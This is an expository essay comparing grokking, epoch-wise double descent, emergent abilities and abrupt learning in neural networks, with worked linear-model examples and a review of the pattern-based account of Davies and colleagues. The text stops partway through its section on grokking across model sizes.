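# Grokking, epoch-wise double descent and emergent abilities: are they one phenomenon?

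## The kinds of late or sudden improvement being compared

A neural network usually improves fast at the start of training and then more slowly, and its performance on new examples roughly tracks its performance on its training examples. Grokking, epoch-wise double descent, emergent abilities and abrupt learning depart from this pattern. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early but gets new ones right only much later. In epoch-wise double descent, performance on new examples improves, worsens and improves again during training. An emergent ability is one that small models lack and large models have. Abrupt learning is a long stretch of training with almost no progress, followed by a sudden drop in error.

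Researchers have linked these effects in pairs. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent are "two instances of the same phenomenon". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking as a small, tractable case of emergence. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, note that abrupt learning often counts as emergence too. Together, these claims would make all four effects one phenomenon, but a resemblance between their graphs is weak evidence for that.

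### Training sets, loss and memorisation

A network learns from the examples in its training set. Researchers keep other examples aside as a test set, which many papers call the validation set, and a network generalises when it does well on them. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

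Accuracy is the share of examples the network gets right. Loss is a continuous measure of error, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. With 113 possible answers, a network that gives them equal probability has an accuracy of about 0.9% and a loss of about 4.7. If it instead gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, its loss rises to 13.8, but its accuracy can fall by at most 0.9 percentage points. So test loss can get much worse while test accuracy looks flat.

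A network memorises when it fits its training examples without finding the rule behind them, as a lookup table would. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, on top of the ordinary update. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, it shrinks them by a tenth of a percent per step. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and often the order of its data, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the result depends on chance.

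A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, one circuit adds numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle.

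### The grokking experiment

The name comes from a 2022 paper, *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on tables of binary operations. Such a table lists the result of combining every pair of elements, as a multiplication table does. The network was trained on some of the entries and had to predict the rest. Each element was represented by an arbitrary symbol instead of digits, so the network could not draw on ordinary arithmetic.

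The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

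How long the network takes to generalise depends heavily on how much data it gets. On a table of the ways to reorder five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves run closer together and the delay shrinks. Long training does not always lead to generalisation, however. On one polynomial table, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised the training data but did not generalise within the step budget, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

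Modular addition has since become the usual test bed; Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, list more studies of it than of any other task. In the version that Nanda and colleagues used, the network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112 and must output

(*a* + *b*) mod *p*, with *p* = 113,

which is the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50 the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on all the others. Their one-layer transformer went through the whole training set at every step, for 40,000 epochs. It quickly reached 100% on the training pairs while test accuracy stayed low, and at around 10,000 epochs test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five seeds.

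The division run and the addition run have the same curve but different training setups. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most alternatives. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, the general name for techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting. Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight studies in which networks generalise without weight decay and three that find it necessary. It therefore makes sense to define grokking by its curve rather than by the training setup. In grokking, test accuracy stays near chance long after training accuracy is near perfect, then rises to a high level.

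Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking has never had a strict definition. People call a curve more "grokking-like" when the gap between training and test improvement is longer, when training performance has levelled off near perfect rather than lower, and when the jump in test performance is steeper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which grokking requires a large delay and a test curve that improves gradually alongside the training curve does not qualify.

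Jeffares and van der Schaar also argue that grokking is an edge case, mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets. Barez and colleagues largely agree but add that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. This makes it harder to explain emergence through grokking, since researchers report emergent abilities in the large models where clean grokking is hard to find.

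### The other three curves

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) described epoch-wise double descent, mostly in image classifiers. As training continues, test error falls, rises to a peak around when the network nearly fits all its training data, and then falls again, while training error keeps falling. They found the same pattern in test error when they varied the network's size instead of its training time, which is model-wise double descent.

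Nakkiran and colleagues deliberately added label noise, meaning wrong labels, to their training data. Each example had a fixed probability of getting a random incorrect label, which was drawn once and kept for the whole run. They found that all forms of double descent were strongest with label noise. Some model-wise peaks appeared without it, but the epoch-wise results come from runs that had it.

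This curve looks different from grokking's. A network in double descent has already learned something useful before its test error rises, whereas in grokking test accuracy stays near chance until the late improvement. But the difference depends partly on which measure is plotted. Davies and colleagues replicated the modular division run and plotted it three ways. The accuracy plot showed ordinary grokking, the log-accuracy plot showed a small double descent, and the loss plot showed a pronounced one. The timing still differs whichever measure is used. In double descent, the peak comes near the point where the network first fits its training data, while in grokking the recovery comes long after that point. Davies and colleagues report that Power's group considered the two effects distinct for this reason.

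Emergent abilities appear on a different kind of graph, where the horizontal axis is scale, in parameters or training computation, and each point is a separate model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. Performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, another family of language models, the jump came at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family and its training as well as on the ability, and Wei and colleagues say that better training data could lower it. They also observed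 that loss on several emergent tasks improves at scales where accuracy is still flat, which later led to the criticism that the choice of metric creates some of these jumps.

In abrupt learning, the horizontal axis is again training time, but now the training loss itself drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers, without weight decay, on tasks such as adding each number in a sequence to its neighbour. The loss stayed at a poor value for a long stretch, called the loss plateau, and then dropped rapidly to its best value. They drew a fresh batch of 256 examples at every step, so the training and test loss curves were practically the same, and memorising a fixed training set could not have caused the delay.

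| | Horizontal axis | Which curve changes | Does test performance first get worse? | Are training data reused? | Is label noise needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training time | Test; training accuracy is already near perfect | In loss, yes; in accuracy, barely | Yes, a small fixed set many times over | No |
| Epoch-wise double descent | Training time | Test; training error keeps falling | Yes, after an initial improvement | Yes | Strongest with it; the main epoch-wise results use it |
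| Emergent ability | Scale, with one point per model | Test performance on a particular task | No, it stays near chance | Not many times over, as in grokking | No |
| Abrupt learning | Training time | Training and test together | No, it is flat | Not in Gopalani and Hu's runs | No |

Grokking and epoch-wise double descent are the most similar pair. Emergence differs most from the others because its curve is plotted across different models, so no single network goes through the jump. Grokking and abrupt learning both have a plateau, but during grokking's plateau the training loss is near zero and the ordinary training signal has almost nothing left to correct, whereas during abrupt learning's plateau the error is still large and training fails to reduce it.

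### What "the same phenomenon" could mean

Calling two of these effects the same could mean that their curves have the same shape, that the same mechanism produces them, that the same intervention removes them, or that they are the same mathematical kind of change. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The shape of the curve is the easiest thing to compare and the least informative. The table already rules out an exact match, and the replotted division run shows that a different measure can change the shape without any change in the network. Even a perfect match would prove little, because different processes can produce similar curves. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and traces the delay to an unusual training setup that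 damaged the network's internal features early on. In modular addition, where the curve looks similar, the paper finds features that improved slowly all along.

Most people who ask whether these are one phenomenon have a shared mechanism in mind. Davies and colleagues propose one: the network learns fast patterns that generalise badly before slow patterns that generalise well. But it is hard to decide how specific a mechanism has to be. "Some things are learned faster than others" would cover almost any training run, while an account based on rotations around a circle fits modular addition and little else. It isn't clear that even grokking alone has a single mechanism. Bertolotti and Cazzola review eleven proposed explanations and conclude that none fully accounts for it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a delayed, abrupt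 closing of the gap between training and test error without a memorising solution, and suggests that the label "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena that look alike.

Interventions give a sharper test because a theory must predict their effects. More training data shortens the delay in grokking, but Gopalani and Hu's networks stalled even with an endless supply of new data, so a shortage of data cannot be the common cause of both delays. An intervention that removes only one effect shows that the two don't share the cause it acts on. Removing both is weaker evidence that they do, because the intervention may work on each for a different reason.

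The mathematical reading comes from physics, where researchers group sudden changes by how they behave near the threshold. A critical exponent is a number that describes how quickly some quantity, such as a waiting time, grows as a system approaches that point, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) puts double descent and grokking in different classes. However, it studies double descent in a linear model, so the comparison may not carry over to the deep networks in which Nakkiran and colleagues saw the effect. Two phenomena can belong to the same class without sharing a mechanism, as fluids and magnets can share exponents although their parts are very different. This sense of sameness is also much stricter than the everyday use of "phase transition" in machine learning. Wei and colleagues apply the term to any dramatic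 change in behaviour that one would not have expected from smaller systems, and Barez and colleagues use it for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous.

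## Why test error can fall, rise and fall again during training

Epoch-wise double descent is the easiest of the four curves to explain, because it also occurs in linear regression, where it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It conflicts with the standard bias–variance trade-off. As a model becomes more flexible, it misses less of the real structure in the data (lower bias) but fits more of the accidents of its training sample (higher variance), so test error should fall and then rise only once. Longer training makes a network more flexible, so practitioners often use early stopping, halting training when test error begins to rise. They may stop too soon if test error would later fall again.

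There are two main explanations. Nakkiran and colleagues treat longer training as another way of making a model bigger. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and that each part has its own U-shaped test error curve.

### The image-classifier experiments

In their basic experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at many widths. In narrow networks, which never got near zero training error, test error fell throughout training. In medium networks, which only just got there, test error fell and then rose, as in the classical U-shaped curve. Test error fell, rose and fell again only in the wide networks.

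The effect appeared with all three optimisers and all three learning-rate schedules tested, and the peak in test error moved with the point at which the network fitted its training data. In some runs with 10% label noise, test error ended lower than its first minimum, so early stopping would have picked a worse network.

Epoch-wise double descent never appeared without label noise in experiments on CIFAR-10, two translation tasks and CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. Chou and colleagues also found that removing label noise eliminated the effect, which matters for the comparison with grokking.

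Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless doubt that randomness in the labels is the real cause of the peak. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, an ideal classifier could get every label right, but the network would train exactly as before and its test error would have the same peak. On this view, label noise is a convenient way to make the data too complex for the network to represent.

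### Effective model complexity

To put model size and training time on one scale, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { *n* : average training error on *n* examples ≤ *ε* }.

"Deep Double Descent" sets *ε* to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. A longer run can fit more examples, so EMC grows during training even though the number of weights stays the same. The paper hypothesizes that when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, anything that increases it will reduce test error. When EMC is close to that number, increasing it may reduce test error or raise it. A wide network passes through this range during training, and the peak in test error appears there.

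The intuition behind this comes from model size. When a model is barely large enough to fit its data, there is effectively only one way to do so, and forcing it to fit wrong labels destroys its overall structure. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. This explanation is harder to apply to training time, because a network has the same number of weights at epoch 100 and at epoch 4,000. "Only one way to fit the data" would have to mean only one way that training can reach by a given epoch.

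The hypothesis also doesn't specify how wide the critical zone is or whether test error will rise inside it, so a run with no peak is compatible with it. A rise in test error far from the point where the model fits its data would count against it, and such a rise occurs in linear regression.

As networks get larger, variance typically rises and then falls, which produces the peak in model-wise double descent. But when Heckel and Yilmaz estimated variance over training time in a five-layer convolutional network, it kept rising. So the second fall in test error seems to have different causes in model-wise and epoch-wise double descent, even if the two curves have the same shape.

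### A fast feature and a slow feature

In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of input features. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and there are enough examples that they are almost uncorrelated in the training sample too. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight separately. For a feature with variance *v* and a step size *η*, the update is

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + *ηv* [*ŵ* − *w*(*t*)],

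where *ŵ* is the weight that best fits the training sample. Each step closes a fraction *ηv* of the remaining gap. Starting from zero, this gives

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) *ŵ*, with *a* = (1 − *ηv*)^*t*.

Here *a* is the share of the weight still to be learned. It shrinks quickly for high-variance features and slowly for low-variance ones.

Because the training labels contain noise, *ŵ* differs from the true weight *w*\* by some error *δ*. The learned weight is therefore off by −*a w*\* + (1 − *a*)*δ*. Squaring this, multiplying by *v* to convert it into prediction error, and averaging over the noise gives the feature's contribution to test error:

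*S a*² + *N* (1 − *a*)².

*S* is the error from ignoring the feature altogether, and *N* is the error from fitting its noise completely. The first term falls during training as the model learns the signal, and the second rises as it fits the noise. If both *S* and *N* are positive, the sum of the two terms traces a U. Heckel and Yilmaz show that, for models with many more examples than features, the test error is the sum of one such U for every feature, plus the noise in the test labels.

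For a worked example, take a step size of 0.1 and two features:

- The fast feature has variance 1 and true weight 1, so *S* = 1 and *a* = 0.9^*t*. Its noise term is *N* = 0.5.
- The slow feature has variance 0.01 and true weight 10, so *S* is again 1, but *a* = 0.999^*t*. It has no noise term and contributes 0.999^(2*t*).

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total test error | Total if *N* = 0 |
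|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.980 | 1.314 | 1.102 |
| 50 | 0.495 | 0.905 | 1.400 | 0.905 |
| 3,000 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.502 | 0.002 |

In the first ten steps, the model learns most of the fast feature's signal and test error falls from 2.00 to 1.31. The model then fits the fast feature's noise while the slow feature has barely started to help, so error rises to a peak of 1.41 around step 38. Error then falls again, but it gets below its first minimum only after about step 105. By step 3,000 it has dropped to 0.50, so stopping at the first minimum would have left the error more than twice as high.

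The last column shows what happens without noise. Both contributions can then only shrink, so test error falls at every step. Because the two speeds still differ, it falls quickly at first and then slowly.

The second fall in this example occurs even though the model is too small to fit all its data. Heckel and Yilmaz simulated the same two kinds of feature with 700 features and 4,200 examples, far too many examples for the model to fit every noisy label. Their formula slightly underestimated the true error but otherwise tracked it well. They conclude that epoch-wise double descent can occur in models on either side of the fitting threshold. This doesn't strictly refute the EMC hypothesis, which is about neural networks, but it shows that the curve can be explained without a threshold.

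The example leaves the slow feature free of noise, following Stephenson and Lee (2021) in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. How much this assumption matters depends on the model. If the slow feature in the example had the same noise term as the fast one, error would still rise after step 11 and then fall to about 0.83 near step 1,100, before climbing to 1.00. In Stephenson and Lee's model the assumption is essential, because they found no double descent under equal noise. Their inputs have the same true variance in every direction, and some directions are slower only because a finite sample happens to vary less along them. Equal noise does the most damage in those slow directions. Stephenson and Lee got double descent by putting noise only into directions with above-average variance. They defend this choice with an informal argument that randomly changed labels don't affect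 all directions equally, and they leave open which kind of noise best describes a real network.

### Removing the second descent

If differences in speed cause the double descent, then changing the speeds should remove it. In the two-feature example, raising the slow feature's step size from 0.1 to 10 makes both features equally fast. Test error then follows a single U, falling to 0.40 at step 15 and ending at 0.50. This minimum is lower than the original best, at step 3,000, and comes 200 times sooner. Heckel and Yilmaz show that, in general, a feature's contribution to test error is lowest when *a* = *N*/(*S* + *N*), and that the best step sizes bring every feature to that point at the same step.

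A deep network has no separate step size for each feature, but its layers can have different ones. Heckel and Yilmaz measured how strongly the output of a five-layer network depends on each layer's weights at the start of training. The weight changes that affected the output most were mostly in the readout, the final linear layer that turns the network's features into an answer. With one step size for all layers, the readout would learn faster than the rest. When they trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and gave the readout a smaller step size, the double descent disappeared and the lowest test error reached during training improved. In ResNet18, slowing the later half of the layers worked too.

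This is much better evidence than a matching curve, because Heckel and Yilmaz used the theory to choose the intervention in advance. It isn't proof, since they have a theorem for very wide two-layer networks but not for these deeper ones. They also found that a two-layer network showed double descent on data with no added label noise, and that a smaller step size for its second layer removed the double descent. So noisy labels may be only one of the things that a fast-learning part of a network can fit wrongly.

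Stephenson and Lee eliminated double descent in ResNet18 in two other ways. They first removed the slow features from the training images by keeping only the 100 principal components with the largest variance, which account for 90% of the total variance and mostly capture an image's coarse structure. The network could still fit its training data, but the double descent disappeared. Test error was higher overall, which makes sense if the deleted features were slow but useful.

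Their other method changed the readout's weights instead of the data. At each point in training, they replaced these weights with values from an approximate formula for where they would end up if the readout were trained to the end on the network's current features. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and test error was no higher than with ordinary training.

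The two groups agree that timing matters, but they disagree about which part of the network is slow. Heckel and Yilmaz say the readout learns too fast, so they slow it down. Stephenson and Lee say the early layers settle quickly while the final layers go on learning and memorise the noise, so they jump the readout straight to its end point. Both changes removed the double descent, even though one slowed the readout and the other sped it up. This supports the idea that double descent depends on the relative speed of different parts of the network, but it makes each group's explanation of which layers are responsible less convincing.

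Stephenson and Lee regard their modified procedure as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because the number of examples the network can fit passes the size of the training set without a peak in test error. That claim seems too strong, because the hypothesis allows test error to fall in the critical zone. But their result does show that crossing the zone isn't enough to produce a peak.

### How much label noise it takes

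The linear model of Stephenson and Lee also predicts when double descent should occur. The ratio of features to training examples must be close to one, and the noise must exceed a threshold. Above a second, higher noise threshold, double descent still occurs, but the second fall no longer makes up for the rise, so stopping early gives the lowest test error.

They tested this on ResNet18 with label noise from 0 to 10%, four network widths and ten seeds per setting. Without label noise, test error fell steadily at every width. In the two wider networks, a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise, about as large as the random jitter in the curve, and became strong at higher noise levels. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

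The second threshold also appeared. Training to the end gave the lowest test error at 2.5–5% noise in the standard-width network and at 2.5–7.5% in the widest. At 10% noise, test error in both networks showed a clear double descent, but the first minimum was lower than the last. Stopping at the first minimum is therefore a mistake only in a fairly narrow band of noise levels.

The exact limits probably depend on the training setup. Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error end below its first minimum in runs with 10% label noise, but Stephenson and Lee found the opposite at the same noise level. The linear model also implies that double descent should disappear again in very large networks. This remains unconfirmed, because Stephenson and Lee did not see it at the widths they were able to train.

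### Comparing the theory with a trained network

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, worked out the whole error curve for another linear model. One fixed linear model, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second, the student, learns from them. The student receives some features at a large scale and others at a small scale, so it learns them at different speeds. Leaving out the noise in the test labels, its test error is

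½ (1 + *Q* − 2*R*),

where *R* measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and *Q* measures how large they are after adjusting for the features' scale. Error rises whenever *Q* grows more than twice as fast as *R*, which happens when the student's weights are growing mainly to fit accidents of the sample.

The gap between the two scales determines whether test error falls a second time. When one scale was 100,000 times the other, the student practically never learned the slow features, and its test error fell, rose and stayed high. With smaller gaps, test error followed almost the same path up to the peak and then fell again. In this model, ordinary overfitting is double descent in which the second descent takes too long to occur. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that grokking might be a related case, in which the model learns slow features long after the training loss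 has become very small.

They compared the linear model with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaging over 50 seeds and varying the weight decay. In the linear model, weight decay works like early stopping because the formula adds the decay strength to the inverse of the training time. Strong decay therefore keeps the student permanently at an early stage. The theory predicts that strong decay lets the student learn the fast features without overfitting them, moderate decay gives a U-shaped test error curve, and weak decay gives double descent. The ResNet18's curves changed in the same way.

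The match is only qualitative. The scale gap of 100 in the linear model wasn't measured in the network. The two plots also use different kinds of error, squared error for the student and the share of misclassified images for ResNet18. But the theory gets a family of curves right as one setting changes, which is harder to do by accident than matching a single curve.

### How networks separate clean from noisy examples

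The linear account explains why error falls again, but not what happens to the noise. In the two-feature example, the fitted noise stays in the fast weight and permanently adds 0.5 to the test error. A deep network can fit nearly all its wrong labels and still do well on new images, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) looks inside networks to see how this happens.

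They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, and tracked the correctly labelled and mislabelled training images separately. Only the seven-layer network showed double descent. For the first 100 epochs, it learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Test loss then began to fall. By that point the network already fitted the wrong labels well, and it went on to fit them more closely.

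Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal activity on images of the same class with right and wrong labels, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled as something else, to see how it kept the two groups apart. The two patterns were nearly identical at first, but began to diverge at around epoch 1,000, just as the network started to fit the wrong labels quickly. The gap was widest in the layers nearest the output. Test images produced activity like that of correctly labelled training images when the network classified them correctly, and more like that of mislabelled ones when it didn't. The network seems to have developed separate ways of processing correctly labelled and mislabelled images, so that fitting the wrong labels did less harm to its performance on other images.

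However, separation can't be the whole explanation. The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and fitted the wrong labels just as closely, but its test loss levelled off instead of falling a second time. The three-layer network overfitted. Nakkiran and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, in which the medium-sized networks overfitted and the small ones kept improving.

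Kubo and colleagues propose that a single unusually active neuron helps produce the second descent. In the seven-layer network, one neuron in the second hidden layer became more than ten times as active as the typical neuron in its layer, starting at about the epoch when the second descent began. Its activity varied with what an image showed and hardly at all with the assigned label. They suggest that it helps compress the images' real structure into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorise wrong labels. The evidence is mostly the timing, and similar neurons also appeared late in training in both smaller networks, which had no second descent.

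## Grokking and double descent as patterns learned at different speeds

In the linear theory of double descent, features that are learned quickly fit noise while slower, useful features are still being learned. Davies and colleagues extended this idea to grokking in a 2022 workshop paper and a 2023 preprint, using patterns instead of features. A pattern is a mechanism the network uses to classify some of its inputs, such as memorising them one by one or applying a rule of thumb. Patterns differ in how fast they are learned and how well they generalise.

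"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" makes two claims. The first is that grokking, like epoch-wise double descent, occurs when a network learns fast patterns that generalise poorly before slower patterns that generalise well, and training ultimately favours the slower ones. A small mathematical model supports this claim. The second is that patterns should develop with increasing network size much as they do during training, so grokking should also appear as networks get larger. An experiment supports this claim.

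### The pattern model

Each pattern has a predictiveness *p*, the probability that it correctly classifies a given training example at time *t*. Davies and colleagues assume that it follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*p*(*t*) = *γ* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *b*))).

Here *γ* is the pattern's maximum predictiveness, *b* is the time at which it reaches half that maximum, and *α* is its learning speed, which sets how steeply its predictiveness rises.

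The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The patterns succeed or fail independently, so with *n* patterns

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Test accuracy depends on a further number for each pattern, *g*, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the pattern generalises. For any set *A* of patterns, let *P*(*A*) be the probability that exactly those patterns classify a training example correctly, and let *G*(*A*) be the average of their *g* values. Then

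test accuracy = sum over all sets *A* of *P*(*A*) × *G*(*A*).

This can be pictured as assigning each new example at random to one of the patterns that cover it, so a pattern that never generalises reduces the benefit of one that always does. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, since a real network treats an input the same way whether or not it was in the training set. They treat training and unseen inputs differently so that the model can represent overfitting.

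Finally, one pattern is preferred, and its own *g* replaces the average wherever that pattern succeeds. This preference represents the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### How much the preference does

Suppose a memorising pattern classifies every training example correctly but does not generalise (*p* = 1, *g* = 0), while a general pattern with *g* = 1 succeeds on half of them. On half the examples, only the memorising pattern succeeds, so they add nothing to test accuracy. On the other half, both patterns succeed, and their *g* values average 0.5. Test accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the general pattern is preferred wherever it succeeds, test accuracy is 0.5.

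If the general pattern succeeds on every example, test accuracy is 0.5 without the preference and 1 with it. Longer training cannot raise the 0.5, because a sigmoid never comes back down and the memorising pattern keeps its share. The final jump to perfect accuracy therefore depends on the preference, which Davies and colleagues assume rather than derive.

Weight decay is too weak in these experiments to explain much of the preference for the general solution, although it is the obvious candidate. Davies and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.001. Over 400,000 steps, those settings would shrink a weight by about 0.4% if nothing else changed it. The original division run had no weight decay, so something else must favour the general solution there. The pattern model doesn't specify what. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, a 2024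 paper, tries to explain the preference through competition between circuits.

### Turning double descent into grokking

For both effects, Davies and colleagues use the same three types of pattern:

- A heuristic pattern is fast and generalises well.
- An overfitting pattern is a little slower than the heuristic and generalises poorly. It soon classifies the whole training set.
- A slow-generalising pattern comes last, generalises well, and is the preferred one.

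The double descent and grokking setups differ only in the maximum predictiveness of the heuristic and of the slow pattern. In double descent, the heuristic covers a lot of the data and the slow pattern covers only some of it. In grokking, the heuristic covers almost none of the data and the slow pattern covers all of it.

In an illustrative example, the heuristic and the slow pattern generalise perfectly, the overfitting pattern doesn't generalise at all, and each pattern finishes developing before the next one starts. For double descent, the heuristic has a maximum of 0.6 and the slow pattern has a maximum of 0.5. For grokking, the heuristic's maximum is 0.01 and the slow pattern's is 1.

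| Patterns learned so far | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0.5% |
| All three | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, with no preference | 100% | 45% | 100% | 50% |

In the double descent setting, test accuracy rises, falls by half, then recovers to slightly above its first peak. The same sequence occurs in the grokking setting, but the first rise and fall are too small to see on an ordinary plot. Without the preference, test accuracy in the double descent setting still improves a second time but ends below its first peak, and grokking stops halfway.

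The table also shows that once the overfitting pattern has classified everything in the grokking setting, test accuracy almost exactly equals the predictiveness of the slow pattern. The test curve rises late and steeply because the model assumes a late, steep sigmoid for that pattern. The model therefore can't explain why the general solution takes so long to develop or why it then develops quickly.

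If grokking and double descent shade into each other, some curves should fall between the two. *Deep Grokking* (2024) describes one in a 12-layer fully connected network. With a small training set, test accuracy began to rise only after training accuracy had peaked, as in grokking. With a larger set, test accuracy rose alongside training accuracy, then rose sharply again after training accuracy had peaked. The second curve combines an early gain from something learned quickly with a late gain from something learned slowly, although *Deep Grokking* distinguishes it from double descent in the loss.

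### A small double descent inside grokking

Power and colleagues had two reasons to suspect that grokking and double descent were distinct. In some of their runs, the second descent in test loss came tens of thousands of epochs after training loss first became very small. They also saw a rise and fall only in test loss, not in test accuracy.

Davies and colleagues found that accuracy does rise and fall slightly. Early in the division run, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0. The theory counts this as a heuristic because the network learns it quickly and it works on new examples. Half of the 9,312 entries in the division table modulo 97 are held out for testing. About 48 of these 4,656 test entries have a dividend of 0, and guessing on the rest gets about 48 more right, for a total of about 96. The observed peak was 96 correct answers, or 2.1%, compared with about 1% for pure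 guessing.

After the peak, accuracy on the other entries falls below chance. Davies and colleagues think this comes from the structure of the table. For any dividend other than 0, each possible answer occurs only once. For example, 5 divided by *b* equals 12 for only one value of *b*. If that entry is in the training set, 12 is the wrong answer for every test entry with a dividend of 5. The same holds for entries that share a divisor. A network that has memorised which answers go with 5 will therefore tend to repeat them on the test entries, where they can't be right.

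Accuracy rises from about 1% to 2%, falls back, and eventually reaches nearly 100%, which is the small double descent in the log-accuracy plot.

The bump is good evidence that grokking involves a fast heuristic, then memorisation, then a general solution, and it removes one of the two reasons for treating the effects as separate. But it fits the formula less well than it fits this sequence. In the formula, if memorisation never generalises, accuracy can fall only on examples that both the heuristic and the overfitting pattern cover. In the network, the fall that Davies and colleagues describe occurs on examples the heuristic doesn't cover, and it depends on a peculiarity of division tables. The formula also doesn't describe the much larger double descent in test loss, because the pattern model tracks only whether answers are right or wrong, not how confident the network is in them.

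The objection about timing is harder to assess. The theory doesn't limit how slowly the slow pattern is learned, so it allows for a very late recovery. But Davies and colleagues turned one effect into the other by changing how much the patterns cover while holding their timing fixed, which explains why the two curves differ in height but not why they differ in timing. The best answer is that the delay varies continuously. It shrinks with more training data, as Power's group found, and also depends on the size of the network.

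### Grokking across model sizes

To test the claim about model size, Davies and colleagues trained transformers with different embedding widths on division modulo 97. The embedding width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol, and a larger width means more parameters. They compared the networks after 400,000 training steps. As the width increased, test loss fell, then rose steeply around the width at which networks began to fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy improved only at larger widths than training accuracy did. They called this model-wise grokking and were the first to demonstrate it.

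This was a real prediction, since no one had reported the effect before. But the effect has a less interesting explanation. If wider networks learn faster, a comparison at a fixed training step will measure the wide ones after their late improvement and the narrower ones before it. Model size would then resemble training time only because it changes how much each network has learned by that step.

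Later measurements make this plausible. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of the modular division table. According to their fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters cuts the time to generalise by slightly more than half.

Song and Ye also tested the idea of competing speeds more directly. For each network size, they measured how many epochs the network took to reach 99% test accuracy on division. They then trained the same kind of network on an equally large table of random answers, which it could only memorise, and measured how long it took to reach 99% training accuracy. If grokking depends on relative speed, it should begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

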